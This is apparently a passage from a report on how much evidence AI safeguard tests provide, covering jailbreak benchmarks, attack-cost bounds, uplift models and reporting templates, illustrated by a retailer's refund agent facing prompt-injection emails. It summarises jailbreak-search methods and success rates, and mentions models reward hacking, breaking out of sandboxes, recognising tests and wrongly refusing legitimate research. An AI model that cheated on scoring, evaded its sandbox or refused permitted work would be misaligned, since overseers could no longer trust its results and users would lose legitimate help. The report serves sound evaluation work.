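Even a fair comparison needs a large sample. Kaur calculates the power of several benchmarks, which is their chance of detecting a real difference. A test with 520 prompts per version has only a 23% chance of detecting that a new version has halved a 1% failure rate. Raising that chance to 80% takes 3,679 prompts per version, although 299 trials without a failure are enough to show that a single version fails less than 1% of the time.

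To show that a model update had cut the share of successful campaigns from 10% to 5%, the retailer would need to run roughly 340 campaigns on each version, costing over half a million pounds per version. It can't afford this, but it has the budget to show that each version stays within the limit.

### From test inputs to real attackers

A bound applies only to the kinds of input tested. Suppose all 520 attack emails are in English, and the agent obeys none of them but would obey half of those written in Polish. The bound of 0.57% is correct for English emails, but an attacker writing in Polish would succeed in about two tries. No formula can rule this out, so anyone applying the bound to real attackers has to make an assumption about how similar they are to the testers.

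Kaur checked one version of that assumption by comparing the prompts in two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. One similarity measure counted shared words and phrases, and the other used a neural network's representation of meaning. On a scale where identical texts score 1, benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 to 0.19 when compared with one another and about 0.06 when compared with the real messages. The two benchmarks also covered a narrow, partly overlapping range of requests, so passing both is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

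The real messages came mostly from ordinary users, and a good attack benchmark should look unlike ordinary conversation, so Kaur says the comparison doesn't show how much benchmarks differ from real attacks. Measuring that difference would take a large public collection of real attacks, which Kaur could not find and considers a higher priority than larger benchmarks. Similar wording is also only a rough guide to similar failure rates, since a model may handle an oddly worded request well.

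The retailer's testers can differ from typical thieves as long as they are at least as likely to succeed, which is why the retailer gives them the findings of the open stage. Anthropic similarly argues that the automated attacker it used on Opus 5 could practise on the test scenarios themselves and make many attempts, which real attackers usually can't. In the coding test, however, the attacker practised against earlier models, so one that practised on Opus 5 itself might have broken more than 13 scenarios.

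The assumption also weakens over time. The retailer's claim runs until the end of August 2027, and a thief that month may know techniques that nobody had published when testing began. A partial check is to withhold some families of attack from the engineers while they tune the filter, then compare its performance on those families with its performance on the ones they saw. Kaur wants evaluators to report this gap. If the filter does much worse on the withheld attacks, the retailer should expect it to do badly on next year's attacks.

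### How much weight the formulas can bear

Kaur does not claim the mathematics is new. The bound for zero failures has been in the medical literature since 1983, and the likelihood ratio is much older. This long history is a reason to trust the formulas, but the weak points are the numbers people put into them.

Kaur's calculations use assumed failure rates because developers publish few measured rates for frontier models. The broad finding that a few hundred prompts are enough to detect failures at around 1%, but far too few at around 0.01%, holds regardless. However, the exact power calculated for a particular benchmark depends on the assumed rate, and someone who assumed 8% where Kaur assumes 1% would find half of the study's eight benchmarks adequate. Putting the eight on a single scale is also a simplification because they measure different things, and one mostly tests whether models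 refuse harmless requests.

The scoring rule also changes the failure rate. If the retailer counted every email that got the agent to request more than 200 pounds, even when the payment software rejected the request, failures would be more common and a test of the same size could measure their rate more precisely. But the test would then measure requests, and the retailer would need a separate argument that few of them turn into payments.

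The biggest open question is whether adaptive attackers can find rare failures with far fewer trials than independent testing would need. Kaur's limit on what feasible tests can show about rare failures assumes that testers are constrained by the number of independent trials they can run. A skilled search might find a one-in-a-million failure in far fewer than a million trials by choosing what to try. Kaur names this as the result that would change the limit, but argues, without proving it, that models which recognise tests would instead make the problem worse. Until someone measures how often skilled testers find rare faults planted in a system, nobody can reliably quantify the evidence that a test campaign with no failures provides against a rare one.

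## How much resistance is enough

The retailer's limit of one successful campaign in ten is invented. Thirty clean campaigns can show that the agent probably stays within the limit, but they can't show whether the limit allows too many thefts. Someone has to choose the limit, and there are four broad ways to do it.

| Type of standard | What it measures | Who usually sets it | How a system could meet it without being safe |
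|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum list of attacks | Whether known attacks work | An outside tester | The developer trains against the list, or makes the model refuse the whole subject |
| Attacker effort tied to risk | How much harm attackers would still cause | The developer | The developer guesses optimistically about attackers |
| Graded levels | How capable an attacker the safeguards withstand | A standards body | The grade covers a configuration that few customers use |
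| Public ranking | How a model compares with its rivals | The publisher of the ranking | The rivals are worse |

### A minimum list of attacks

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards in July 2026, together with its *AI Security Leaderboard*. The standard covers 67 attack techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. A model meets the standard if no readily found combination of these techniques reliably gets it to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. FAR.AI based the standard on what the better-defended developers already do, so a developer can meet it with publicly described defences.

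The techniques combine in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, had one experienced red-teamer put together another 500, and tested them all on four leading models. The full test had 72 harmful requests in each of five domains, with radiological and nuclear weapons counted as one domain. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, then on 24, and dropped it from a domain if it succeeded less than half the time. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

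| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 58 dollars |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 278 dollars |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above 14,200 dollars |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above 14,200 dollars |

Expertise made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones.

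For the 58 and 278 dollars, FAR.AI simply divided what it had spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But a real attacker needs only one, and has to be sure that it works. An appendix therefore models an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests and checks the promising ones on about 100:

expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works

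The model's cost estimate also rises if the successful combinations are near-copies of one another, because the attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find. This attacker would pay 102 to 206 dollars to break Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and 307 to 581 dollars for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The AI models stay in the same order, but the ranking of the domains changes. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at 24 dollars, whereas in the appendix cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which random search broke Grok.

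### What a cost bound means when nobody finds a jailbreak

If no combination works, the last factor in the formula has no finite estimate. FAR.AI replaces it using the rule of three, a shortcut for tests with no failures. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 do. An attacker drawing at random would then need at least 333 tries on average to find one. At a hypothetical price of 40 dollars per combination, that comes to about 13,300 dollars. FAR.AI's own figures give 14,200 dollars.

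This bound depends on the size of the search as well as the safeguards. A tester who tried only 100 combinations and found nothing would get a bound about a tenth as high for the same model. The bound is also an average. FAR.AI describes it as the minimum an attacker would have to spend, which is too strong because an attacker can be lucky. If three combinations in 1,000 work, someone who tries 100 has a 26% chance of finding one.

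The hundredfold gap between the models disappears in biology. Random search found no universal jailbreak there on any of the four, so the figure for each is 14,200 dollars. The launch post's statement that 58 dollars was enough to extract harmful information in every domain is therefore easy to misread.

The scoring may be part of the reason. When FAR.AI compared its automated graders with people on 600 responses, the graders missed a third of the biological responses that people had called successful. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked every time would score about 67% and never count as universal. The miss rate can't be that uniform, because ten expert-guided combinations reached 75% in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, a zero in biology is weaker evidence than a zero in cyber, where the graders missed 11% of successes.

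FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running them at this scale would have cost too much. It acknowledges they can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that none of the listed attacks broke. FAR.AI also tested only chat, without tools, and didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

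FAR.AI acknowledges that a pass means little. A model that passes has withstood one set of attacks, whereas a failure shows that a model can be broken by techniques its competitors already stop. Even without new attacks, a model could pass in two ways without being safe. All 360 requests are harmful, so a model that refused every chemistry question would do well in that domain. An attack that worked on 70% of a domain's requests would also not count, although it would be very useful to an attacker.

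### Attacker effort tied to risk

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* discusses what threshold a developer should set for a given level of risk. A list of attacks can't be used to set that threshold, because the list is the same whether the potential harm is minor offence or a pandemic. AISI suggests the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, in which the developer first decides how much expected harm it will accept and then calculates whether the safeguards keep the expected harm from its AI assistant below that level.

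The calculation, which they call an uplift model, has five steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Red-teamers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many requests each person gets through and how long it takes.
2. The developer combines these records into one curve of evasion time, and extends it beyond the range that the red team covered.
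3. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they are willing to keep trying, and how likely they are to succeed without AI.
4. The developer tests a version of the assistant without safeguards, and experts use the results to estimate how much faster an attacker would succeed with it.
5. The developer adds the evasion time to the time that the attack would take with the unprotected assistant.

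The last step assumes that safeguards delay an attacker and do nothing else:

chance of success after (working time + evasion time), with safeguards = chance of success after the working time alone, without safeguards

The expected harm per year is then the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success across attackers with different amounts of patience. The developer subtracts the harm that would happen without the assistant. (The paper's printed equation for harm without AI contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, which appears to be a misprint.)

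Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices attempt some harm ten times a year, and red-teamers find that evading an assistant's safeguards takes as long as the rest of the work. An attacker who spends 90 days with the protected assistant then gets as far as one who spends 45 days with an unprotected version.

| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts a year | Chance of success without AI | With the unprotected assistant | With the protected assistant |
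|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 90 days | 3 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 180 days | 1 | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.066 | 0.310 | 0.128 |

The assistant adds 0.244 successes a year without safeguards, or about one every four years, and 0.062 with them, or about one every 16 years. If the developer has decided to accept at most 0.1 added successes a year, it can release the assistant only with its safeguards.

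If there are 20 attempts a year instead of ten, the protected assistant adds 0.124 successes, so it fails. It also fails with ten attempts if evading the safeguards takes half as long as the red team found, because it then adds about 0.12. The developer measured the evasion time, but the number of attempts is a guess, and a factor-of-two error in either is enough to reverse the decision.

Most of the inputs are expert guesses: the number of attempts, the attackers' patience, their chance of success without AI and the damage from a success. The estimate for the unprotected assistant comes partly from tests and partly from judgement. Only the evasion time comes directly from red teaming. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative. For instance,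 the model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, although news of a working jailbreak might attract more people.

A developer that wants a particular answer can get it by adjusting the guesses. It can also inflate the measured part by choosing requests harder than those an attacker needs, or by training the safeguards on the red team's own attacks so that those testers take longer. Clymer and colleagues allow such training only as part of the developer's normal patching. Their red-teamers earn bonuses for getting past the safeguards, own no shares in the developer, and are removed if they do much worse than the other testers.

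Writing the guesses down still helps, because an outsider who thinks 10 attempts a year is too low can put in 20 and see that the conclusion changes.

The amount of resistance needed also depends on conditions outside the system. AISI mentions hardening critical infrastructure as another way to reduce risk from misuse. In the model, this lowers either the chance that an attempt at misuse succeeds or the damage if it does, so safeguards that were too weak could become adequate without being changed.

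### Graded levels for AI safeguards

GovAI's 2026 report on biological misuse proposes a middle option between a single pass mark and a full risk calculation. It sketches how an evaluator could combine results into "safeguard levels", each adequate against certain kinds of attacker.

The first recommendation is shared benchmarks, so that different companies' results can be compared. Developers would break results down by type of biological risk, and report how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model is afterwards, since a bypass that impairs the model is less dangerous than one that leaves it fully capable.

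*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of roughly this kind. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts in three sets. Models should refuse the 249 most dangerous prompts from any user, refuse the 149 about sensitive research unless the user is a vetted scientist, and answer the other 144, which are harmless though some sound alarming. A model can't score well on all three sets by refusing everything, which closes one of the gaps in FAR.AI's list. But the prompts are direct requests with no jailbreak attempts, so a good score is evidence about which requests a model refuses, not about how well its refusals hold up under attack.

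Scale AI's *Fortress* tests for both harmful compliance and wrongful refusal by pairing each adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart. It ranks models by risk and reports each model's rate of wrongful refusals beside its risk score, so readers can see whether a low risk score comes from refusing too much.

Results may not be comparable even when they come from the same benchmark. In a project on biological evaluations, NTI (2026) points out that good reporting can reveal differences in settings and procedures but cannot establish that two tests measure the same thing.

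*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) supports GovAI's call for a separate verdict on each major deployment, arguing that an open consumer assistant and a platform for verified life scientists should not have to meet the same standard. In its tests of 16 combinations of model and agent software, the models wrongly refused many routine research tasks and failed to recognise many concealed threats. Refusal rates varied so much between providers that the paper finds no consensus on how much research value to give up for safety. A grading scheme would have to settle that question or leave it to each deployment.

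GovAI also wants requirements to rise as a model becomes more helpful to an attacker, even within one capability tier. Otherwise a developer could use the same safeguards for the weakest and strongest models in a tier. If vetted researchers get a less restricted version, the developer would add other oversight to compensate.

Combining all this into one level is the hardest part. GovAI notes that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards in the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. Averaging across all these safeguards could also let excellent monitoring make up for a filter that stops nothing, even where the harm happens before anyone reads the logs. Setting the level by the weakest essential safeguard would avoid this, but would ignore the added protection from safeguards that back each other up.

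A grade can also rest on a list of measures. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) defines a level of protection against organised cybercrime and insiders through 262 security controls, which address 31 ways of stealing a model's weights. The approach would carry over to bypass, though theft is a different problem. An auditor can check the controls without hiring attackers, so a company could have all 262 in place and still have a gap that only an attacker would find.

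### Grades for safes and for computer products

Safe manufacturers have long sold safes rated by how many minutes they resist attack. Under the American standard UL 687, a safe rated TL-30 has kept out skilled testers with hand and power tools for 30 minutes of working time. The clock stops while they rest or change tools. Someone with enough time could still open the safe, but 30 minutes is enough if guards arrive within 20 minutes of an alarm. Clymer and colleagues reason similarly when they compare the month a developer needs to respond with the time it takes for risk to build up after a jailbreak.

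A TL-30 rating covers only a safe's door and front face, and a buyer who wants all six sides tested needs a different rating. A high grade for the refund agent's filter would have the same limitation if a thief could bypass the filter and forge an approval.

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, grades attacks by difficulty. Evaluators give an attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires, and the total is its "attack potential". In the scheme's general table, the attack by the retailer's thief would score about six: two for up to two weeks of work, three for proficiency, one for easy access, and nothing for public knowledge or ordinary equipment. The lowest band of attack potential runs up to nine, so a product this thief could break would not earn even the lowest grade.

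This kind of scale is useful because it forces people to say which attacker they mean. Its well-known weakness is that the manufacturer usually drafts the document that defines what the evaluators will examine, and can leave out an awkward feature. The certificate also applies only to a particular version, which is a bigger problem for an AI system whose supplier updates the model every few months.

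A more basic difference between AI safeguards and safes is that once one person finds a universal jailbreak, everyone else can copy it, while every burglar who attacks a TL-30 safe has to put in the 30 minutes. Smart card evaluators deal with a similar problem by scoring the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of using it. A grade for AI safeguards would need both scores, because an expert may take three months to find a jailbreak that a novice can then use in three minutes.

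### What a public ranking can tell a buyer

Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December with 17 benchmarks, 12 of which it developed with NVIDIA. The benchmarks cover prompt injection, chemical and biological risks, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, keeps editorial control and lets others reuse the results. It also sells testing and security products to AI companies, including leading developers whose models it ranks. One of NVIDIA's models came last on prompt injection, so the partnership did not obviously lead to favourable treatment.

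The models' ranking depends heavily on the hazard. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. On reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated 62.8% of the time. A retailer choosing a model for the refund agent should look first at the prompt injection figure, which an overall rank would hide.

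A gap as wide as 2.3% against 94.3% is good evidence for choosing one model over another, but it doesn't show that the better one is good enough. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the target rate for reward hacking is "very close to 0%", because agents meet chances to cheat many times a day. An agent with a rate of 0.8% would still rank first, but if it met 100 such chances a day, it would cheat on most days.

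A model near the bottom of a ranking might still be adequate for an agent that can only suggest refunds to a member of staff who checks each one. Ranks also stay the same if all the models improve or get worse together, so a buyer should look at the rates and ignore the ranks.

A developer can move up a ranking by training on the benchmark's published material, which is one reason Scale AI keeps some of its prompts private. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", but that depends on the benchmarks staying hard to train for.

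### A fixed floor or a bar derived from the harm

Supporters of a fixed floor argue that an attacker refused by one model can try another, so the public's safety depends on the weakest capable model available. FAR.AI makes this argument for its standard, and Marshall and colleagues, who call the practice "safeguard arbitrage", make it for theirs. A floor also requires no guesses about how many attackers there are, and FAR.AI suggests that governments could write it into procurement rules.

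Governments could use a published minimum for how well a model's safeguards must resist attack. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how officials improvised when Anthropic released its Fable model to the public. They feared that people would get around its safeguards and passed on their concerns informally. With a published minimum, they could at least have asked whether the model met it.

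Those who want a bar derived from harm reply that a floor based on current practice does not reflect how bad a failure would be. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that evaluators should ask how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm, which the uplift model is meant to calculate. On this view, a model without dangerous knowledge needs few safeguards, and a very capable one may need far more than any competitor has.

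FAR.AI's two strongest models have a lower bound of $14,200 on the cost of an attack, but the novice in Clymer and colleagues' example may have almost $30,000. The result therefore meets the floor but doesn't settle the risk question. The true cost could be far above $14,200, but the search was too small to establish that the novice couldn't afford it.

The derived bar has its own weakness because it depends on the choice of baseline. Clymer and colleagues compare a world with the assistant to one without it. If a developer instead counts the help that attackers can already get from other companies' models, it can argue that its own model adds almost nothing, because Grok 4.5 costs 58 dollars to break. Every developer could make the same argument about the others, and all of them could weaken their safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar moving baseline in its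 draft scale for rating single jailbreaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A fixed floor avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on competitors' safeguards.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since FAR.AI accepts that a full safety case needs detailed risk modelling. If a model with dangerous capabilities fails the minimum standard, that is a good reason to reject a safety claim about it, and the standard takes little effort to check. But only a threshold derived from the harm can justify calling resistance "enough", and anyone who uses one should have to defend the baseline as well as the guesses.

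### Whether one in ten is enough for the refund agent

The retailer can derive a bar more easily than most, because the harm is money. The thief in its threat model spends up to 500 pounds and has five accounts, each with an order. If the thief finds an email that yields 900 pounds and uses it on all five orders, the gain is 4,500 pounds. The attack loses money on average if:

chance of success < cost of the attempt / gain from a success = 500 / 4,500 ≈ 11%

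One in ten is just below that, even before counting the thief's 20 hours of work. So the invented limit is defensible against this thief, at least if the motive is money.

The calculation depends on the gain staying at 4,500 pounds. A thief who has a working email could open 45 more accounts, spend 100 pounds on an order for each, and get 900 back every time. The gain would then rise to about 40,000 pounds, and the break-even chance of success would fall to 1.2%. To support a limit that low, the retailer would need about 240 clean campaigns, which would cost nearly 400,000 pounds.

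Limiting the gain would be much cheaper. The payment software could pause refunds above 200 pounds after the fifth in a day, and a clerk could check each day's approvals with the staff who supposedly gave them. A successful attack email would then bring in at most 4,500 pounds before someone noticed, and a success rate of one in ten would again be low enough.

If ten such thieves tried during the six months of the claim, the retailer would lose about 4,500 pounds on average at the limit, less than a tenth of the 57,600 pounds it plans to spend on testing. On these numbers, the retailer should pay for the daily check first. The case for the full set of campaigns then depends on how much the retailer doubts the guess of ten thieves and whether it can rely on the clerk to make the calls.

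## What the written record should contain

The retailer's 36 campaigns will produce email logs, payment logs, testers' notes and a list of repairs. An insurer is unlikely to read all of that, and in a year the retailer's own staff may struggle to reconstruct the testing from it. Whether or not a law requires one, the retailer needs a short document that lets someone who wasn't there judge how far to believe the claim.

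### The ten items

| Item | What to write down | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and threat model | The full wording, the date of registration and any later change | A writer who has seen the results can adjust the claim to fit them |
| Version and configuration tested | The model, its instructions and settings, the tools and every safeguard | A change to any of these can change the result |
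| Differences from the live system | Each difference, and which way it probably pushes the result | A safeguard may work only on the test copy |
| Testers | Skill, employer, access, hours, budget and pay | Failure by a weak or hurried team is weak evidence |
| Procedure and scoring | The kinds of attack, the unit of trial, the rule for success, the grader's error rates and the stopping rule | The same logs can produce very different success rates |
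| Every result | All runs, including abandoned ones and successful attacks, as counts | A clean run means less if three others came before it |
| Fixes and retests | What changed after each bypass, who attacked it again and for how long | Nobody knows that a repair works until someone has attacked it |
| Harmless requests blocked | The number blocked and the size of the sample | A filter that blocks everything passes every attack test |
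| Known gaps | Attackers, inputs and harms that the tests left out | A gap that is minor for one reader may be crucial for another |
| Argument | Each step from the results to the claim, with its assumptions | Two people can draw different conclusions from the same counts |

The record should identify the full configuration that the testers attacked, because a model's name and version number are not enough. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* treats every result as the performance of one configured system under one test procedure. The configuration includes the system prompt, settings, surrounding software, tools and safeguards, and a change to any of them can alter the result without a new model release. For example, switching a model's reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can change its score, and evaluators don't always report the setting. The refund agent's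 supplier could change such a default without changing the "version 4.2" label on the system the retailer rents.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra included a comparison with Claude Fable 5.2 that needs its settings and task counts recorded. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" setting and compared it with Fable at Fable's maximum setting. Astra's score covered 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model.

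Testers sometimes deliberately use a system that differs from the live one. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks, and that the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. This is strong evidence of the model's ability, but not evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. Conversely, NTI points out that a good result in a safeguard test is evidence about the controls in that configuration, and the underlying model may still have the dangerous ability.

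Developers sometimes publish bad results. In early tests, the GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI adjusted the limits on what the models refuse and tightened the default restrictions on riskier cybersecurity requests. It acknowledged that the tighter restrictions hinder some legitimate research. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting the weakness plainly and considers it partly mitigated.

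A model needs retesting after a change to what it refuses, because such a change doesn't make the model harder to jailbreak. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes replaying jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and running new rounds of automated red teaming. A record should report both. It should also show when its author edited it, as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) does with a change log.

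Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a layout worth copying for the argument and the known gaps. Its case about misaligned models in high-stakes settings consists of eight numbered claims, some with numbered sub-claims, followed by a list of limitations. With this numbering, a critic can dispute claim 3.4 without reconstructing the whole argument.

They also let a developer report which of its claims a new model has weakened, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.2. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, likes this format but fears that a developer who reports only the changes will dismiss each one as small and keep relying on an old argument that is no longer credible. The retailer's argument fits in a paragraph, so the retailer can write a new one each time it renews the claim.

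### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes a template for reporting a null result. It has 22 fields, which a developer fills in once for each model and each category of harm.

| What the fields cover | Fields | Does the developer already have the data? |
|---|---|---|
| What the test counted | Harm and threat model; type of procedure; unit of trial; number of trials; number of failures; responses sampled per prompt | Yes, in the test logs |
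| How far the trials overlap | Correlation within families of prompts; effective sample size; upper bound, with and without a correction for clustering | Mostly, although a clean run can't reveal the correlation |
| The standard for the evidence | Smallest difference the test should detect; power to detect it; required likelihood ratio | Only if it set the standard before testing |
| How well the procedure separates unsafe systems from safe ones | Success rate against an unacceptable system; success rate against an acceptable one; discrimination per trial; likelihood ratio achieved | Only with a positive control, plus an assumption about acceptable systems |
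| How far the result carries over | Distance between test inputs and real ones; consistency across rewordings; gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks | Often only after extra tests |
| The conclusion | Strongest claim the test supports; whether the harm may be too rare to test for | It can work these out from the other fields |

A reader weighing a clean run mainly needs the unit of trial, the number of trials and failures, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation, and the two success rates. The reader can use these to calculate the bounds and the likelihood ratio independently. The fields for the standard are there to stop a developer from deciding what counts as good evidence after seeing how much it has.

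Kaur says that a laboratory already has the data for every field when it runs the evaluation. This is true of the counts, so a developer has little excuse for leaving them out. It seems too optimistic about the success rate against an acceptable system and the distance between test inputs and real attacks, which are both hard to measure. For those two fields, a developer should enter a cautious bound or write "not known".

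The last field covers harms that may be too rare to test for. In it, the developer states that clean test results cannot prove these harms are absent and names the other evidence it relies on.

Kaur also made a preliminary review of nine public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published between 2023 and 2025. Only one result included both an exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. No document reported how far the trials depended on one another.

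The Claude 2 report of July 2023 counted flagged prompts but not harmful responses. Four of its 328 prompts were flagged, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts, a range Kaur considers informative. Without a count of harmful responses, their share could be anywhere from 0.2%, if one of the five responses to each flagged prompt was harmful, to 1.2%, if all five were. The report mentions that one prompt succeeded in about half of its samples, so responses to the same prompt were clearly related.

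Nine documents are a small sample, and the latest dates from May 2025. Practice has improved in at least one case. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gave the number of scenarios in its browser test and the number of attempts in each.

Reports still often give percentages without counts, which makes it hard to judge how precise the percentages are. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If there were 200 independent requests, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 17, and its true failure rate could plausibly be between 5% and 13%. With 2,000 requests, the range would be about 7% to 10%. The improvement over the older model is convincing with either count, but a reader needs the count to judge whether failures stay below 10%.

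### What STREAM requires, and what safeguard tests add

Kaur's template is mostly about statistics. STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts, covers the whole description of an evaluation. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** which ability the test measures, for which threat, and what score would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks it. The report also has to include a sample question, with dangerous parts removed.
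- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there were, how the evaluators checked the answer key, and how well the graders agreed.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and what the evaluators did to get the model's best performance.
- **Performance:** typical and maximum scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
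- **Baseline:** how well people did on the same test, or another comparison if that isn't feasible.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what it expects from models in the near future, whether anyone notable disagreed, and how long staff had to study the results before deployment.

The record should state how much time the staff who wrote the conclusion had between the final test and the launch. This is an unusual detail to include, but it is easy to provide. A reader should trust the conclusion less if the staff had only one afternoon.

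Reviewers using STREAM give a report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The information must all be in a single document, so a human baseline that appears only in a benchmark's original paper earns no credit. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for accurately describing a very poor test.

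They wrote the first version for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, and they say that following it is not sufficient for red teaming. In a capability test, evaluators try to get the highest score they can, and a low score is reassuring only if they tried hard. If the safeguards are on, the model may look less dangerous than it would after a jailbreak. In a safeguard test, the safeguards have to be on, and attackers try hard to get past them.

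A record of a safeguard test therefore also has to state what the attackers knew, what they could access and how long each campaign lasted. It has to include every bypass with its repair and retest, the harmless requests the safeguard blocked, and how capable the model remains after a bypass, which GovAI asks developers to report. It should replace the human baseline with the same team's success against a positive control, because a virologist's score helps readers judge a model's knowledge of virology but not the effectiveness of a filter.

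### Claude Fable 5.2 against the list

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The case for releasing Fable widely therefore depends heavily on its safeguards.

Anthropic says those safeguards are as robust as the ones in Fable 5.1. In early testing they also blocked about 55% fewer requests, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This is an improvement if the requests that now get through are harmless, but a total can't show that. Suppose the old filters blocked 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and the new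 filters block 450. The new filters might still catch all 100 harmful requests, or only 50. The total falls by 55% in both cases, so the record has to include separate counts of harmful and harmless requests.

Readers also can't interpret "as robust as Fable 5.1" without looking up Fable 5.1, and STREAM's one-document rule is meant to prevent that sort of search. In that model's card, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. A less severe jailbreak wouldn't contradict this statement, so readers also need to know where "critical" begins. Anthropic has pointed out that no agreed framework exists for describing a jailbreak's severity, and has published a draft of its own.

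The June 2026 card for Fable 5 gave counts for several tests. SC Media reports that a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults, drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two jailbreaks worked on specific, simpler tasks. Reporting those two meets the list's requirement. The number of attempts is harder to use because the result depends on how many were independent. The figures imply an average of 36 seconds per attempt, so most attempts were probably quick variations or came from programs. If all 100,000 were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance that an attempt yields a universal jailbreak would be 0.003%. If the 1,000 hours amounted to 50 separate campaigns of 20 hours, the bound would be 5.8% per campaign.

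In another test, the company 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed. One failed campaign gives an upper bound of only 95% on the success rate of such campaigns. 10a Labs also tested Claude Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards attached, so the result is evidence about the filters, but Fable's own refusals may be stronger or weaker than Opus's.

Anthropic has run other tests on Mythos and applied the results to Fable. For example, it described the vulnerability of Mythos 5 "and by extension Fable 5" to attacks on agents. Mythos results probably give a cautious estimate of Fable's risk of harm, because Fable has additional filters. However, they can understate how often Fable blocks harmless requests, because those filters can block requests that Mythos would answer.

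The fallback models make the system even harder to describe. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for biology requests. A test that counts every block as a success for the safeguards would miss any harmful help in the older model's reply.

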